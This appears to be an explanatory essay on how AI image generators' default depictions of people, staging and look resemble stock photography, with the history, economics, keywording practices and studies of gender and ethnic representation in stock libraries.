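# How AI image generators inherited the conventions of stock photography

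## Stock photographs, image generators and what a default is

An AI image generator is a model that makes a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. Midjourney, the Stable Diffusion models and the image tools inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini all do this. Many of the people and scenes they produce look like stock photographs, the ready-made images that companies license to advertisers, publishers and designers. A typical example shows an attractive, well-lit person smiling in a clean, generic place. Stock photography developed its conventions, or repeated ways of showing a subject, over most of a century before image generators existed. Despite the resemblance, it is hard to establish whether the generators got their conventions from stock libraries or from another source that looks similar.

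The prompt "a nurse" leaves out most of what a realistic picture of a nurse has to show. The nurse must have an apparent sex, age and skin colour, a facial expression, a pose, and clothing, such as modern scrubs or a white cap from the 1950s. The picture also needs a setting, with or without a patient, as well as a direction for the light and a height and distance for the camera. The generator has to supply whatever the user doesn't specify.

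Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, ran the prompt "a nurse" more than a thousand times on Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator that Stability AI released for anyone to download. They discarded pictures without a clear front-facing face and ran a classifier on the rest. It labelled 94.6 percent of the nurses as women. For the prompt "a doctor", it labelled 90.7 percent as men. They also blended each set of faces into an average portrait, and emotion-recognition software scored the nurse portrait 95.7 percent for happiness and the doctor portrait 0.1 percent. Scores on blended faces deserve some caution, but neither prompt specified an expression.

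Generated nurses do not differ much from the real workforce in sex. Women made up 87.3 percent of registered nurses in the United States in 2025, according to the labour statistics in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a paper on a dataset of generated pictures. In the same dataset, Midjourney showed a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave just the name of the job, and nurse was one of the 11.

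### The stock photograph and the stock library

A stock photograph is a picture taken or kept so that many buyers can license it for uses nobody knows in advance. A company that collects, labels and licenses such pictures is called a stock library, agency or image bank. Getty Images, Shutterstock and Adobe Stock are among the largest. Wolff (2025), in *The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI*, explains that "stock" is the trade's word for visual content that already exists. The alternative is to commission a shoot, which means paying for a photographer, models, travel and equipment, and risking bad weather.

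The buyer of a stock picture normally pays for permission to use it, so the library can license the same picture to others. In *Pictures for rent* (Eye magazine, 1994), the designer Abbott Miller describes a 1989 photograph of two meshing gears that its photographer, Lester Lefkowitz, sold more than 250 times. It appeared on the covers of both an accounting journal and a law journal. Pictures that must suit so many buyers tend to be generic.

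The business took shape in the 1920s, when illustrated magazines and advertising were growing quickly in Europe and the United States. In 1920 the American agency H. Armstrong Roberts sent its customers a printed catalogue, the first of its kind according to the Eye magazine essay. For decades afterwards most libraries were rooms of filing cabinets. Picture researchers borrowed slides, chose some for publication and sent the rest back. Many of the slides were outtakes from commissioned jobs. Who first took pictures purely on speculation is disputed. The agency Comstock dated the idea to 1974 or 1975, but Roberts's family dates it to the 1920s, and Miller found many deliberately multi-purpose pictures in agency files from the 1930s to the 1950s.

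Large glossy catalogues of stock photographs spread in the 1980s. Until then, an agency that sent out an original colour slide risked losing it, and most slides wore out after about five trips to the printer. In 1985 Kodak introduced better duplicating film, which let an agency circulate a hundred or more copies of a successful picture. Production houses began to hire models and shoot specifically for the catalogues, with signed releases that allowed almost any commercial use.

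The stock photography trade went digital in the 1990s. PhotoDisc, founded in Seattle in 1991, sold discs of pictures that customers could pay for once and use repeatedly. In 1997 it agreed to merge with Getty Communications of London, and the merged company became Getty Images. By the mid-2000s, Getty and its rival Corbis had together bought more than 40 agencies. iStockphoto, which opened in 2000, and Shutterstock, which opened in 2003, introduced microstock. Large numbers of contributors, many of them amateurs, supplied pictures that sold online for as little as 25 cents, while a traditional agency might charge several hundred dollars or more. Getty bought iStockphoto in 2006, and Adobe bought Fotolia, another microstock company, in 2014.

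Buyers find pictures in online stock libraries by typing a search, and Alamy alone offers more than 390 million images. Contributors and libraries therefore attach keywords and descriptions to each picture. Wolff notes that these cover what the picture literally shows, including the age, sex, ethnicity and clothing of the people in it, as well as its mood and the concept it stands for. Image generators learn from data in the same form, very large sets of pictures with descriptions attached.

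### From captions and noise to a new picture

The text paired with a training image is its caption. In data scraped from the web, the caption is usually the page's alt text, a short description for people who cannot see the image. Developers of newer models often have another model write the captions. Alt text tends to leave out the obvious. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) points out that people write "banana" far more readily than "yellow banana", so in training data captioned this way, the word "banana" is paired mostly with images of yellow fruit.

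Stable Diffusion and many of its rivals are diffusion models, which learn by removing noise from pictures. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, set out the standard recipe. Training takes a picture x₀ (usually in compressed form, to save computation) and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

The weights αₜ and σₜ depend on the step t. At low steps the picture is nearly intact, and at the highest it is static. A neural network receives the noisy version xₜ, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the noise added. When the picture is almost pure static, there is little information in its pixels, so the best estimate relies on the caption and on how pictures with similar captions usually look.

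To make a new picture, the model runs the process in reverse, starting from random noise instead of a photograph. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) describes how the noise-removing network uses these vectors. At each step, the network estimates the noise and removes some of it. A setting called guidance makes the picture follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. After a few dozen steps, a decoder turns the result into an ordinary image. The image depends heavily on the starting noise, so the same prompt can produce many different pictures of a nurse.

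Details that the prompt omits appear as the image is generated, some of them early. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to read the internal state of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through its 28 steps and answer questions about the finished picture. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question was what colour the letter would be. By step 6, the language model's answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as good as they would get, but its answers about clothing, hair and colour improved a good deal after that. The researchers warn that a wrong answer at step 6 might mean either that the detail did not exist yet or only that the language model could not find it. They also tested only one generator.

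Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for the part of the network where details left open by the prompt take shape, such as the colour of the blooms in "a photo of flowers" or the sex of the subject in "a photo of a person". They call these details implicit decisions. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they could predict the person's eventual sex more accurately from the layers that relate parts of the picture to one another than from the layers that bring in the words of the prompt. This fits the idea that an unspecified trait emerges as the picture becomes consistent with itself. The prompt's wording still strongly affects the odds of each outcome, as tests with near-synonyms show.

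### Underspecified prompts and defaults

Nearly every prompt is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the picture must show. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, observed that any description of reasonable length omits much visual information, including the surface of a carpet, the position of the light source and the fact that people are wearing clothes. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses a more critical term, "attribute hallucination", for details that a generator fills in. Its examples include a wedding cake that always comes out tall, tiered and white, and a child who is always smiling outdoors in neat clothing. The term is a little harsh, since a generator has to make the cake some colour, but it matters whether it chooses the same colour every time.

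A default is what a generator usually produces for whatever a prompt leaves open. It is a distribution, such as the percentages of women and men, so identifying it requires many pictures. One picture of a female nurse reveals almost nothing about the default, because a generator that produced men and women equally often would still make such a picture half the time.

Rassin and colleagues put numbers on this. They count a "default behavior" when at least 80 percent of the pictures share one value of an attribute. In one of their examples 98 percent of the cookies were round. For a finer measure they use normalised entropy,

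Ĥ = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ n

where p is the share of pictures with each value and n is the number of possible values. The score is 0 if every picture is the same and 1 if all values come up equally often. The split of 94.6 to 5.4 among the Stable Diffusion XL nurses works out at about 0.30. The score has no direction, so it would be the same if 94.6 percent of the nurses were men.

Defaults differ between generators, and a change of wording that most people would think trivial can flip them. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 400 pictures for each of four prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, the current versions in January 2026. Face-analysis software classified the following shares as women.

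| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The software classed about 96 percent of the people in each generator's images as white. The default skin colour was therefore much the same in both products, but it makes little sense to speak of a default sex for people in AI images generally.

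Any figure for a default should also be reported with its prompt and counting method, because both can change the result. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 100 pictures of a social worker with Stable Diffusion XL, and their software classified at least 71 as men. Ding and colleagues, using the same generator, got 23 percent men. The two teams used different classifiers and different prompts. Gupta and Brown spread their pictures over five phrasings, including "a headshot of a social worker", while Ding and colleagues used only the occupation's name and kept only front-facing faces. Gupta and Brown also checked 50 pictures from across their study by eye and agreed with the software on 48, so classifier error on their side is unlikely to explain the entire gap.

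A default is also different from a limit. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, score separately what a generator does unasked and what it can do on request. One older model of theirs showed little variety in the colour of refrigerators until the prompt named a colour, and then it complied readily. Their benchmark leaves out people, but the distinction carries over: a generator that nearly always makes nurses female may have no trouble with "a male nurse". (The word has a second use in this literature. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, apply "default images" to the lookalike pictures that Midjourney returns for unrelated prompts, for instance when a prompt contains terms unknown to it. That is a separate phenomenon.)

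### People, staging and look

A generator could have inherited three things from stock photography. The first is the people, meaning their apparent sex, age, skin colour and ethnicity. The second is the staging, which covers their pose, placement, expression, clothing, objects and surroundings. The third is the look of the picture, such as its lighting, colour, sharpness and framing. For example, a picture of a nurse might show a woman in her twenties (people) smiling at the camera with folded arms in an empty corridor (staging), under soft, bright light with a blurred background (look).

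These need separate treatment, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A generator might produce equal numbers of male and female nurses and still put all of them in the same corridor with the same smile. The causes may differ too. The tendency to show mostly female nurses could come from the web at large, where stock pictures are only part of what a scraper collects, while the soft, flattering light could come from a step that selected training pictures for their beauty.

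Most of the measurements so far concern people, since software can count faces more easily than it can judge a pose. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their blended portraits, which centre on the face, can hide biases in setting, objects and body position. It can also be hard to separate who appears from how they are styled. Balestri's software measured darker skin in the pictures from Gemini, most of them of women, than in those from GPT. But many of the women wore blush or other warm-toned make-up, which shifts the measured colour, so part of the apparent difference in who appears was probably a difference in styling.

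## How the business of stock photography produces generic people

A stock photographer usually takes pictures before finding buyers, whereas a photographer on commission knows what the client wants a picture for. The same picture of a nurse might appear in a hospital brochure, an insurance advertisement or a newspaper article about pay, and it earns the most if it suits all three. The photographer therefore chooses the model, staging and look with many uses in mind.

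The fullest account of the trade comes from Paul Frosh, a professor of communications and journalism, in the article *Inside the image factory* (2001) and the book *The image factory* (2003). According to the book's summary, the industry produces about 70 percent of the images that define consumer cultures, though that share would be hard to measure exactly. In a later chapter, *Beyond the image bank* (2013), Frosh describes stock production as a chain of guesses. Photographers look at which pictures and subjects have succeeded to guess what an agency will see in a new picture. The agency guesses what its clients, mainly advertisers and marketers, will see in it, and the clients guess what consumers will understand. Frosh calls the stock photograph "a deliberately probabilistic entity", meaning that its makers design it for a range of likely readings without knowing which one a buyer will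 need.

Malevé quotes this passage in *Lost in Compression* to argue that stock agencies, like image generators, are probabilistic systems because they make predictions from what recurs. The comparison is useful but loose, because the people in Frosh's chain, unlike a diffusion model, have money at stake and can decide to try something new.

Stephen Mayes, writing as an insider in *Stock Photography*, says that he and his colleagues "scour the ads" and "sweat the demographics" for signs of a market. Agencies also issue "want lists" of the pictures they are looking for. According to Miller's essay in Eye magazine, the agency Photonica, which opened in Tokyo in 1987 and in New York in 1990, offered unusually specific and moody pictures in reaction to the standard stock look. They sold well, so a larger agency, FPG, brought out an imitation catalogue, and requests for similar pictures appeared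 on the want lists. Lester Lefkowitz, the photographer of the much-licensed gears, has said that agencies "react purely to whatever sells".

Sales figures are a poor guide to what buyers might want if they had the choice, because they cover only the images on offer. If photographers have taken few pictures of nurses in their sixties, an agency has few sales of such pictures to learn from and no obvious reason to ask for more.

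### What reuse does to a picture

The picture first has to be legally safe to sell. Libraries that serve advertisers supply what Wolff calls released images, which come with permission from the models and the owners of recognisable property. In an interview about Getty's own image generator, quoted by Malevé, Getty's chief executive Craig Peters gave examples of the risks, such as the Empire State Building, tattoos and a smiley-face firework whose design belongs to one company. The simplest precaution is to leave such things out, for example by photographing a nurse with no visible tattoos in a corridor with no hospital name on the wall. Hiring a model is also easier than working on a real ward, where every patient and colleague in the frame might have to sign a form. Getty promises to cover its clients if a picture leads to a lawsuit, so it has its own reasons to refuse anything risky.

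Controversy can limit sales too. Miller notes that photographers in 1920s Germany who worked without a guaranteed commission had a reason to avoid political subjects, because they could sell a generic picture to both liberal and conservative magazines. Buyers may still use a neutral picture for political purposes. *Ordinary and Extraordinary Images* (2022), an article on stock photographs in Irish abortion campaigns, reports that the anti-abortion group Youth Defence faced an investigation in 2013 over whether it had broken the licence for an iStockphoto picture of a young woman that it used on posters and billboards.

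Designers need to combine a picture with text, logos and other pictures, and a busy background gets in the way. The trade calls isolating a figure from its surroundings "silhouetting", and some collections come with the backgrounds already removed, according to Tobias's *Re-Use Value* (2006). Tobias also reports an informal 2001 survey of agencies, in which Getty customers who did their own searches most often typed "People", "Business" or "Computer". Those who asked Getty's staff to search had more specialised requests, and "Cut Out" and "Nobody" were among the most frequent.

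Hansen and Machin (2008) describe the results in the most detail, in *Visually branding the environment*. They analysed 600 of the 50,800 pictures that Getty offered on the environment and climate change. Backgrounds were often blurred or absent. Rooms had large windows, little furniture and no clutter, and overexposure made many scenes bright and airy. These are two analysts' judgements, and their counts are less striking. The label "studio shot" applied to 2,631 of the 50,800 pictures, or about 5 percent. An environmental collection includes many landscapes, but plain studio backgrounds were clearly not universal.

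Stock photos tend to show little of a place even when their labels name it. Hansen and Machin found 155 search terms for settings, and almost two thirds of them named a real location, such as Morocco or California, but the pictures often showed only some trees or a smiling face. Clothes and props similarly turned people into types. The scientists looked like the office workers, except that they wore white coats instead of suits.

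Most of the 55 terms for actions described things like sitting, laughing, looking or jumping, which change nothing around the person. Hansen and Machin conclude that viewers are meant to judge these people by their appearance and feelings, since it is often unclear what they are doing. This helps to explain why stock photos show nurses smiling at the camera with folded arms. Such a photo can illustrate an article on staffing, training or trust in hospitals, while a photo of a nurse inserting a drip is mostly useful for articles about drips.

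Finally, a stock photograph needs a concept. Tom Grill and Henry Scanlon, who founded the agency Comstock, asked photographers to shoot for "concept" and not "content", and to think in "word pictures". A concept works best when viewers understand it immediately. In Getty's environmental pictures, grass seedlings sprouting between the keys of a computer keyboard stood for innovation, and a man looking at a globe through binoculars stood for vision. A picture normally expresses one such idea, but the idea can suit many products. Hansen and Machin give the example of a child with a cuddly toy, which can illustrate almost any childhood worry.

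Stock photographers don't always use white backgrounds. In *Perfect Strangers in the City*, the communication scholar Giorgia Aiello (2022) observes that since the early 2000s they have borrowed cluttered settings, grain and sun flare from documentary and social media pictures. A newer library called Stills markets itself on this kind of authenticity. Daniel McCarthy, chief executive of its parent company, FM, says in Disegno's *Stock Creep* that the best photographers are working out how to make pictures look as if they "didn't try". This look takes effort and, like the white background, is based on a guess about what buyers want, so a candid-looking picture of friends in a park can be as much a stock convention as an office handshake.

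### Keywords and search

Before online search, agencies sorted their pictures into printed catalogues. Image Bank divided its pictures among six 500-page books called Life, Sport, Nature, Travel, Work and Ideas, according to Typotheque's *One Picture, 1,000 Word*. A physical print could sit in only one folder at a time. Disegno retells a story about a librarian at the New York Public Library who found a second copy of a picture of a urinating cow in the "Cow" file. He moved the copy to "Urination", where he had noticed steady public interest. A digital picture can be filed under any number of subjects if someone gives it the right keywords.

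Keywords matter to sellers because buyers will almost never come across a picture that search does not return. Wolff notes that Adobe Stock trains its contributors to write accurate keywords. The major libraries have also added filters for ethnicity, which work only if somebody has labelled each person in advance. Hansen and Machin print the full list for one picture, an office worker seen from behind in an overgrown cubicle. It has 30 terms, which fall roughly into four groups:

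- **The person:** "Caucasian Appearance", "30s", "One Man Only", "Office Worker"
- **The scene:** "Cubicle", "Moss", "Indoors", "Sitting"
- **The image itself:** "Rear View", "Horizontal", "Colour Image"
- **What it could stand for:** "Growth", "Excess", "Ideas", "Sustainable Resources"

The label "Caucasian Appearance" describes something that people writing alt text for the web would rarely mention. Stock keywords include such obvious details because a buyer may search for them. They therefore describe images unusually completely, which later made them useful as training data.

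A complete set of keywords is not always accurate. Tobias discusses a studio portrait of a small child with an umbrella, taken at the start of the twentieth century. The child was Otto Bettmann, who later founded a large picture archive. One agency's keywords for the portrait included "Jewish", "German", "American" and "Archivist", none of which is visible in it. The list left out the period, which a historian would want first. Keywords for ethnicity or nationality can therefore come from information outside the picture or from a guess.

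Accounts also differ on how carefully the trade labels its pictures. Wolff, a lawyer who writes sympathetically about the industry, describes its keywords as precise, because accurate labels help buyers find what they need. *Ordinary and Extraordinary Images* describes a built-in vagueness that increases profits. A search for pictures of anti-abortion activists, for example, often returned their opponents as well. Both incentives probably exist, since a library wants buyers to be satisfied with their results and each contributor wants to appear in as many results as possible. *Taking Stock* (Aiello, 2016) reports on photographers who tried to manipulate the search rankings for cheese.

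The pictures cover a narrow range of concepts. Hansen and Machin found 113 conceptual terms among their 600 pictures, and the themes began to repeat after only 100 pictures. At least 88 of the terms were positive, such as "togetherness", "freedom", "purity" and "confidence". Only seven described negative states of mind, including "loneliness" and "anxiety", and those seldom appeared. An environmental collection might be expected to contain more worry than most, so the shortage probably reflects what Getty's clients wanted to buy. Because the terms are mostly positive, photographers who plan shoots around them will ask models to smile.

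### What a 25-cent download rewards

Microstock strengthened these pressures by cutting what a photographer earns from each sale. Suppose that a photographer spends 500 dollars on a shoot, that a library accepts 50 of the pictures, and that the photographer keeps 25 cents per download. These figures are invented, and real payments vary. The shoot breaks even when

500 ÷ 0.25 = 2,000 downloads, or 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 downloads per image

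An older kind of agency might charge 300 dollars for a licence. If the photographer kept 30 percent, or 90 dollars, six sales would pay for the whole shoot. That percentage is plausible, since Getty once paid 20 to 30 percent to photographers whose work it found on the photo-sharing site Flickr, according to Hyperallergic's *Stop Talking Shit About Stock Photography*.

The difference between six sales and 2,000 changes which subjects are worth photographing. A photo of a beekeeper in a particular village might well find six buyers, but probably not 2,000. More buyers will want a family at a kitchen table or colleagues around a laptop. In the 2001 survey, the top search categories across agencies included "Baby", "Business", "Family" and "Woman", while "Man" was a top search at only one agency. The survey is old and small, but it gives an idea of which subjects could sell that many times.

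The same sum gives photographers a reason to shoot variations. If the library accepted 100 pictures from the shoot instead of 50, each would need only 20 downloads. The cheapest way to get more pictures is to keep the same model and lighting and change the expression, the prop or the clothes. In an afternoon, one woman can pose as a nurse, a teacher and a manager, looking pleased, thoughtful and surprised in each role. As a result, some faces become very familiar. Aiello gives the example of Rebecca Givens, who for more than a decade was among the most widely used models in royalty-free pictures. Aiello found her face in the window of a dental practice in Leeds.

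Competition partly offsets the pressure toward generic pictures. Getty Images' *Editorial Standards* puts the number of contributors at more than 488,000. With that many suppliers, the thousandth picture of a smiling nurse may earn less than the first good picture of a rarer subject. A photographer can do well in a small niche if enough buyers search for it. Niches that few people search for remain hard to fill at 25 cents a download, however much the missing pictures might matter to those few.

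### Mood in place of record

David Machin made the best-known case against image banks in a 2004 article, and restated it with Anders Hansen in the study of Getty's environmental pictures. He argues that image banks have moved photography from bearing witness towards symbolism. A news photograph records a particular event in a particular place, while a stock photograph stands for an idea, usually one that companies want people to associate with their brands, such as freedom or harmony. When editors illustrate the news with such pictures, the subject takes on the same mood.

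Hansen and Machin give the example of an article about climate change and farming on the Daily Telegraph's website, illustrated with a photograph of a wheat field in golden sunlight under a clear blue sky. In Getty's collection, pictures of recycling generally showed smiling children beside gleaming bottles. The sample of 600 pictures included only five of factories, all highly stylised, and four of traffic jams, under blue skies. Hansen and Machin argue that such pictures hide the causes of environmental damage and offer personal feelings in place of solutions.

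The evidence supports the description better than the wider criticism. Hansen and Machin set aside the editorial photographs of current events that Getty also sells, so they studied only pictures intended for promotion. They acknowledge that climate change is difficult to photograph. They did not ask readers what they made of the pictures, and they leave open whether repeated use shapes what people expect.

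Frosh replied in *Is commercial photography a public evil?* (2020), a chapter that Aiello discusses at length. He thinks critics are mistaken to study stock photographs one at a time, as if they were famous images that people stop to look at. People see them in large numbers and half notice them. The strangers in them look like approximations of people we have already met. Frosh suggests that getting used to strangers in this way could be good for public life, and asks whether genericity might be "a positive social, political or ethical force".

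Aiello accepts much of this, but she thinks the details of the pictures still matter. During the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic she walked past that dental practice in Leeds almost daily, and came to look forward to seeing the smiling people in its windows, who struck her as both comforting and slightly tone-deaf. Hyperallergic makes a simpler defence, that clichés allow people to understand a stock photograph instantly.

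Machin's side can also argue that people rarely object to stock photographs because they only half notice them. *Ordinary and Extraordinary Images* makes this argument about the 2018 Irish referendum on abortion. Some posters against legalisation used ordinary stock photographs, which made the message appear softer than it had with the graphic images of earlier campaigns.

Kennedy, Aiello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 people in the United Kingdom who followed the news online for *Generic visuals in the news as public images*. Many called stock photographs in general boring, lazy or unrealistic, but their reactions to particular pictures were often warmer. One woman who criticised stock photographs as unrealistic saw a picture of smiling young people taking a group selfie and wanted to read the article to find out why they were happy.

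The study has two weaknesses as a defence of stock photography. The researchers invited participants to bring pictures they had noticed in the news, which favours pictures that catch attention. Also, some of the strongest reactions were to photographs that look more like records than like stock in Machin's sense, including one of a refugee child in front of a television, from a documentary project on refugees, and one of displaced Afghan children.

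A more ordinary picture in the study, of a person using a calculator, could support either side. One man thought it showed how much more expensive life had become. The picture clearly meant something to him, as Frosh and Aiello would expect. But it contained no information about prices, and he treated a staged photograph as evidence, which is what worries Machin.

Frosh's argument also depends on who the familiar strangers are. Aiello found that the people in the pictures she saw on the streets of European cities were overwhelmingly white in appearance. If such pictures make viewers comfortable with strangers, they do so mainly for the kinds of strangers the trade has chosen to show.

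## How stock libraries have shown ethnicity, gender and occupation

A library of several hundred million pictures is too large for anyone to count all the people in it, so researchers usually run a search and study the top results. These samples miss lower-ranked pictures but come close to what a designer with a deadline would see.

### Teenagers in four libraries

In *Visualizing teens and technology*, Thurlow, Aiello and Portmann (2019) studied 600 stock photographs. In October 2015 they searched Getty Images, Shutterstock and Alamy for teenagers and technology, chose the "most popular" option and kept the first 200 results from each library. Five coders recorded 20 features of the pictures, such as the number of people, their apparent sex and the direction of their gaze.

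The people were all female in 41 percent of the pictures and all male in 23 percent. Mixed groups were about twice as likely to have a female majority as a male one. The people were all white in 71 percent and all people of colour in only 12 percent. Thurlow and colleagues call this distribution "disproportionate but also inexplicable". They did not compare it with a particular population, but white people are a minority worldwide.

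The staging varied little. Facial expressions, where the coders could read them, were positive in 73 percent of the pictures and negative in 1.5 percent. Most backgrounds had little or moderate detail, and people really looked at each other in just 2 percent of the pictures. The search phrase probably accounts for some of this, since a picture about technology needs a device and people tend to look at it. It does not explain why so many of the teenagers were white or female. The composition figures are less reliable than the counts of people. In an early check on the Getty pictures, the coders disagreed most about composition, and they tightened their rules without running the check again.

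Part of the imbalance between girls and boys may come from casting. Getty Images, describing a shoot with British teenagers, calls boys of that age "notoriously challenging to secure for stock photography". The imbalance also reaches newspaper readers. Thurlow and colleagues found a story reporting that half of teenagers, boys and girls alike, had sent sexual pictures of themselves. The illustration showed two smiling girls looking at their phones.

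Six years later, a smaller study of a different library produced similar numbers. Kvåle (2023), in *Critical literacy and digital stock images*, examined the first 150 results for "teenager" on Colourbox, a Danish library whose customers include large Scandinavian companies. Of these pictures, 33 percent showed only female subjects, 24 percent only male subjects, and 69 percent only white subjects. None showed only non-white subjects, even though Kvåle counted doubtful cases as non-white.

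All 23 pictures that included a non-white person also showed white people, and the non-white person was often the only one in the group. The only close-up of a person of colour showed an adult reaching out to a distressed white girl in a doctor's office. Kvåle also found no teenagers with visible disabilities and none with a hijab, turban or cross. The few scenes of bullying showed only girls, and the few scenes of drug-taking showed only boys.

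Kvåle argues that Scandinavian classrooms are now much more mixed than the pictures, though a Danish company might reasonably expect its customers to want mostly white teenagers. A teacher looking for a photograph of two Somali friends doing their homework would have found none in the first 150 results. This was one search in one library, so the evidence is limited.

### Ethnicity in pictures and in keywords

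When a group picture includes one person of colour, the library can sell it as a picture of either friendship or diversity. A writer for POPSUGAR Australia complained that stock sites were "compartmentalising Black people into scenes that the majority can accept" and leaving out their other activities and emotions. Shutterstock replied that its barriers to entry were low and that everyone had a fair chance. That may be true of uploading pictures, but not necessarily of how the search engine ranks them.

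Getty Images makes a similar criticism of advertisers in *Understanding Inclusive Visual Storytelling*, a search guide for customers. The guide cites research in which 94 percent of brands showed people of colour but only 15 percent represented their culture beyond skin colour. These figures describe advertising, not Getty's own library.

The same guide recommends 17 search terms for race and ethnicity, from "Filipino Ethnicity" to "Maori People", but none for white people. Getty has used such a term, since one of the pictures that Hansen and Machin described in 2008 had the keyword "Caucasian Appearance". Leaving it out makes sense in a guide to finding diverse pictures. But the omission also fits the counts above. A buyer who searches only for "teenager" mostly gets white teenagers, so buyers who want pictures of other teenagers have to add a term.

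### Who does which job

Two studies have compared Shutterstock's pictures of workers with American labour statistics. Song (2021), in *Investigating representational biases in stock photo website search results*, found imbalances of perceived race and gender across occupations, relative to both the statistics and an equal split, though their size varied. Song also noticed that some contributors avoid choosing which race or gender to show by using illustrations, silhouettes or close-ups of hands and arms. These pictures suit more buyers but often still contain clues to sex and skin colour.

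*Female librarians and male computer programmers?* (Singh, Chayko and colleagues, 2020) covers only four jobs but compares Shutterstock with Twitter, Wikipedia and the New York Times website. Overall, women were overrepresented as librarians and nurses and underrepresented as programmers and civil engineers. According to Schumann's summary for Rutgers University, stereotypes were strongest where algorithms did most of the selection, as on Twitter, while Shutterstock and the New York Times site were more likely to go against them. Singh attributes the difference to people having more direct control over what appears on those two sites.

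Counting the women pictured in a job does not measure how they are portrayed. Entis's *Meet the Executive Leading the Charge to Change Stereotypical 'Women at Work'* describes the two traditional types as a young, thin, white woman smiling in a suit and heels, and a woman frazzled from trying to have it all. Its subject, Pam Grossman, then Getty's director of visual trends, believed that such pictures had changed over the previous decade. In 2014 Guy Merrill, an art director at Getty, said that pictures of girls climbing trees and boys baking had risen to the top of the company's bestseller list. This is the company's own account, and it describes sales, which can change much faster than the collection as a whole.

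### Lean In, Genderblend and the politics of gender

In 2014 Getty and Lean In, a foundation set up by the Facebook executive Sheryl Sandberg, launched a collection of pictures of women, girls and families, which grew to more than 7,000 images. Its motto was "You can't be what you can't see". That September Getty also announced a trend called Genderblend, which it promoted with articles, videos and webinars. The label covered women in traditionally male jobs, men looking after children, children free of gender rules, and transgender people.

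*When corporations come to define the visual politics of gender* (Aiello and Woodhouse, 2016) analyses this promotion and the 374 pictures tagged "genderblend". One of the two researchers had interviewed 40 Getty photographers, six of whom had pictures in the set. They used close reading, so they describe tendencies without counting most of them.

One study found that Getty's pictures that "flipped the script" on gender treated women and men differently. The women were firefighters, robot engineers and jet pilots. They worked in busy, cluttered places that the photographer kept in focus, and the pictures showed in detail what they were doing with their tools. Several of these pictures, including a series on female maritime engineers in Seattle, also belonged to the Lean In collection. The men were fathers changing nappies, and they tended to be muscular and bearded and to wear checked shirts,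 as if to reassure the viewer that childcare had not changed them.

Getty used the word "blurring" in its promotional material about transgender, androgynous and queer people. Most of the pictures showed these people in a studio or in a tight portrait against a plain background, and drew attention to tattoos, chest hair or wrinkles. Few showed them with colleagues or relatives, though work and family are two of the most important subjects in stock photography. Aiello and Woodhouse conclude that Genderblend showed heterosexual men and women as part of everyday life but only made the others visible. Some of the labels were also poor. One series showed a long-haired model in conventionally feminine clothes under the title "Transgender man", which Aiello and Woodhouse call grossly incorrect.

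Aiello and Woodhouse's wider argument is about who decides how gender is pictured. Getty supplies so much of the world's commercial imagery that its categories spread well beyond its own website. It presented Genderblend, a sales category, as social progress, citing the philosopher Judith Butler and comparing transgender visibility with the civil rights movement. They think this reduces a political question to a choice among products. Customers who want a progressive picture choose from the versions of equality that Getty has selected, so the company may come to define "the world's visual politics of gender". Aiello and Woodhouse do not mind a company taking a benevolent role up to a point, but they object to Getty presenting itself as politically engaged in order to serve its business.

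The article gives better support for its account of the pictures than for this prediction. It does not track how the 374 images were used, and they are a tiny part of Getty's collection. Aiello and Woodhouse note that old clichés, such as women laughing alone with salad, continued to sell alongside the new pictures. Getty was also shaping ideas about gender just as much before Genderblend, though with less publicity, when its top results for a working woman showed someone smiling in heels.

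For this reason the case for the programmes is fairly strong, even if Getty's motives are commercial. A library has to choose whom it shows, and the pictures of maritime engineers show women at work better than the clichés Entis describes. Some of the faults that Aiello and Woodhouse found are easy to fix, for example by photographing transgender people at their jobs. Their complaint that one company makes the selection is harder to answer, because Getty would also choose any pictures it added.

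Getty argues that buyers and the public want the change. Its search guide reports that searches for diversity and inclusion rose 298 percent between 2019 and 2020. The guide also cites a survey in which eight out of ten people thought that seeing different people was good, but just as many felt more comfortable with what they knew. An advertiser could use that survey to justify choosing either diverse or familiar images.

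### Filters, commissions and specialist libraries

The main libraries' ethnicity filters help buyers who already want a picture of, say, a Filipino engineer. But the filters add no pictures to the library, and buyers who don't use them get the same results as before. Changing the order of the unfiltered results would affect more buyers, and Wolff says the companies also use keywords in their search algorithms to show people of different ages, races and genders.

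Other programmes produced new pictures. Project #ShowUs gave Getty a collection that Getty's search guide lists alongside "No Make-up", "Stretch Mark" and "Vitiligo", so the project was mainly concerned with how women's bodies look in pictures. This affects both the choice of model and the styling. Adobe Stock Advocates commissions work from photographers in underrepresented communities. This directly changes who takes the pictures, and probably also who appears in them and how they are posed, though Wolff gives no figures for the results.

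Several small companies set out to fill the gap. Wolff names TONL, Mocha Stock and pocstock, and The Drum (2021) adds Nappy, which specialises in pictures of Black and brown people. These companies widened the supply but did little for designers who searched only the large libraries. Getty offers to make pictures to order where its collection has gaps, but its search guide for the bank Citi describes these as exclusive, so other customers would not normally find them.

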